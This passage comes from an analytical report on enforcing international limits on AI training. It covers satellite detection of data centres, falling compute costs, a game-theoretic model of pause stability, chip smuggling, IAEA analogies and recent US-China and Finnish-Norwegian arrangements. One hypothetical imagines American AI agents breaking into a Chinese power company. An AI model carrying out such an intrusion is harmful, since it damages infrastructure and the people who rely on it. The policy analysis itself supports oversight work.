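The counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed some sites, particularly in China. Electricity records don't help much in finding the smallest ones, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. Small sites also employ fewer people who might report them.

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. For satellite surveillance, they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one study, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The 10,000 estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap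 and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

They find no comparable breaking point for tracking new chips or monitoring known sites, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. This is a reason to start registering chips even before governments agree on a limit.

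### When training gets cheaper

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed compute limit gradually allows more dangerous models. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, it would need 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

At the chip speed assumed earlier for estimating training compute, 10,000 chips would need about 289 days for the original training run. Four years later, 123 chips could produce a model with the same capability in the same time. Satellites could probably find the original site, but the later one would fit in a container or two. Inspectors would have to watch at least 10,000 data centres, instead of 1,325 at most, and search many more ordinary buildings.

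The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after four years | Chips needed for a 289-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 625 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 123 |
| Fivefold | 1.6 × 10²³ | 16 |

All three rates are plausible. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous ability could be different. An agreement might also slow the fall if it banned the large experiments developers use to find better methods.

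Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring more sites under the agreement and make hidden ones harder to find. Faster chips would add to the problem because fewer could do the same work, and methods for training one model across several distant sites would add to it too.

### Why a long pause becomes harder to enforce

Even if training never got cheaper, a pause could become harder to enforce because countries would keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Before the pause, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (picking up ideas from the leader).

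If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ.

Here u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lead.

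During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's main example. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips to close the same gap. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice cheating and respond.

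Gan then asks whether inspections can deter cheating, using these payoffs for each country:

| Outcome for the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheating government in time, its rival resumes development and both get 1.0. When the chance of being caught in time is d, cheating brings an average of 3.2 − 2.2d. Complying brings 2.5, so d must be at least 32% to deter cheating.

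Inspectors detect an ongoing breach at a rate of m per month, so their chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, they need a rate of 0.032 if they have 12 months and 0.067 if they have 5.7. Each country loses 27m from monitoring and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach 32%. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries would no longer accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

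| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

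For comparison, Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause between the US and China.

Gan presents the dates as illustrations because no evidence establishes how much governments value winning or the cost of monitoring. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. His general result, that the time available to respond shrinks as stocks of chips grow, depends much less on these choices. Governments could avoid this effect by limiting the number of chips as well as how chips are used. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a limit on chip production.

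A 32% chance of detection leaves a 68% chance that a secret programme would succeed. The risk of detection is enough to deter a government that compares average payoffs, but it gives a country little protection against a government that decides to take the risk.

### Chip export controls as a test

US export controls are the closest existing test of cross-border enforcement. Since 2022 their main purpose in AI has been to keep the most advanced chips out of China, though officials also used them against Anthropic's models in June. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the controls are an attempt to prevent uncontrolled acquisition.

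Many chips have reached China anyway. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for 14 sites of 10,000 chips each, about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, or 1,400 sites of 100 chips each. A treaty inspector who could not narrow the range would not know whether to look for one hidden 10,000-chip site or dozens.

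The think tank also reported that the Commerce Department's export bureau had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which many chips pass. Tracking every chip under a treaty would require far more inspectors.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty for their part in a smuggling network. The network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, replacing Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, roughly half the minimum number that satellites could reliably detect at a single site. Allegations of chip smuggling to China arose again in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

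Customers can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips on 16 November, including those in overseas data centres that rent to Chinese customers. A treaty could have the same problem even if inspectors knew where every chip was. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

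Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China never agreed to them and so has little reason to help Washington find smugglers. A government that had signed a treaty could, if it were willing, register its own chips, open its records and prosecute companies that hid chips. But a government that planned to cheat could protect the smugglers instead.

US export controls still have some effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, US customs officers will have less control over China's computing power, and a future treaty would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories.

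### Who could punish a great power?

Advocates of an international AI body often compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material at its sites, take samples and review camera footage. The comparison works well for counting chips and fairly well for inspecting data centres. It works less well for checking what the chips do, because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also run a banned experiment.

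The IAEA cannot impose a penalty that would deter a great power. If its board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those sanctions. These five are also the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The treaty's other members must accept inspections of all their nuclear material but can leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

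An AI agency with the same design would be weakest against the US and China, which have the leading AI developers and could each veto sanctions against themselves. Its findings could still be useful, because other countries would have better reason to act on a finding by independent inspectors than on an accusation from a rival government that may have invented the evidence. The agency would have to work quickly, though. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovery and response brings the last workable month of the pause forward from 18.9 to 10.9.

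No outside authority could enforce the limits that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to place on their nuclear arsenals, so each relied on detecting a breach early enough to build up its own forces in response. Gan's model applies the same idea to AI, where governments would punish a breach by resuming development. This would expose everyone else to more risk, as happens when rival developers retaliate by skipping their own tests.

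The threat to resume development may also be hard to believe, because the danger that gives governments a reason to sign the agreement can also deter them from carrying out the threat. With the payoffs in Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But with the much higher dangers from Gan's simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, so the follower can cheat without fear of a response. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

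Sanctions by other countries would help because they punish the cheater without requiring anyone to race. In Gan's main example, a country caught cheating by inspectors gets a payoff of 1.0 after its rival responds. If sanctions reduced that payoff to 0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and the pause could hold until nearly month 31 instead of month 18.9.

The countries that supply the chip industry could impose such sanctions by withholding processors, memory or manufacturing equipment. Trade penalties have supported an agreement before. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. However, the US already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. It could instead offer to relax its export controls if China complied. Sanctions against the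 US would be harder to organise, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on it for their defence.

### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, no government had accepted a binding international limit on AI development. The US and China had agreed to talk, and a group of other countries had called for stronger oversight.

| Arrangement | What it commits anyone to do | Published checks or penalties |
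|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | None |
| US-China incident channel | Set up a way to communicate about AI incidents | None |
| Shenzhen understanding | Keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to the US | None |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Nothing binding | None |

During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi Jinping first agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their two-day summit in Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes similar wording from both governments, which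 planned the next exchange for November.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither Washington nor Beijing said which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would have to tell the other. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, a call could help Washington persuade Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the published terms don't require Washington to call, and nobody could use the channel to inspect the agents' developer.

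On 10 November, Bessent described plans for a direct channel to report serious incidents and for exchanges on testing models before release. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operating, and no public report had confirmed that it was by early December.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026).

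Even on Bessent's account, it is unclear what would count as a breach. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work. Because the understanding concerns the military use of AI, a developer could comply with it and still release an untested model.

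Finland and Norway proposed something closer to an enforcement body. On 21 September, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

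The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call gives the institution no power to punish a breach and does not set the thresholds at which governments would meet. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call is not binding and does not itself create an agency or a testing regime. AI companies as well as governments took part in a separate declaration in Paris on 9 November. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that its supporters pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

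The US and China did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Among the countries that dominate the chip supply chain, the Netherlands signed, but South Korea and the US did not. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, wants the US and China to join. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he prefers a new UN body like the IAEA but left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. These choices may make the call easier to sign, but Trump still rejected "globalist" regulation in November.
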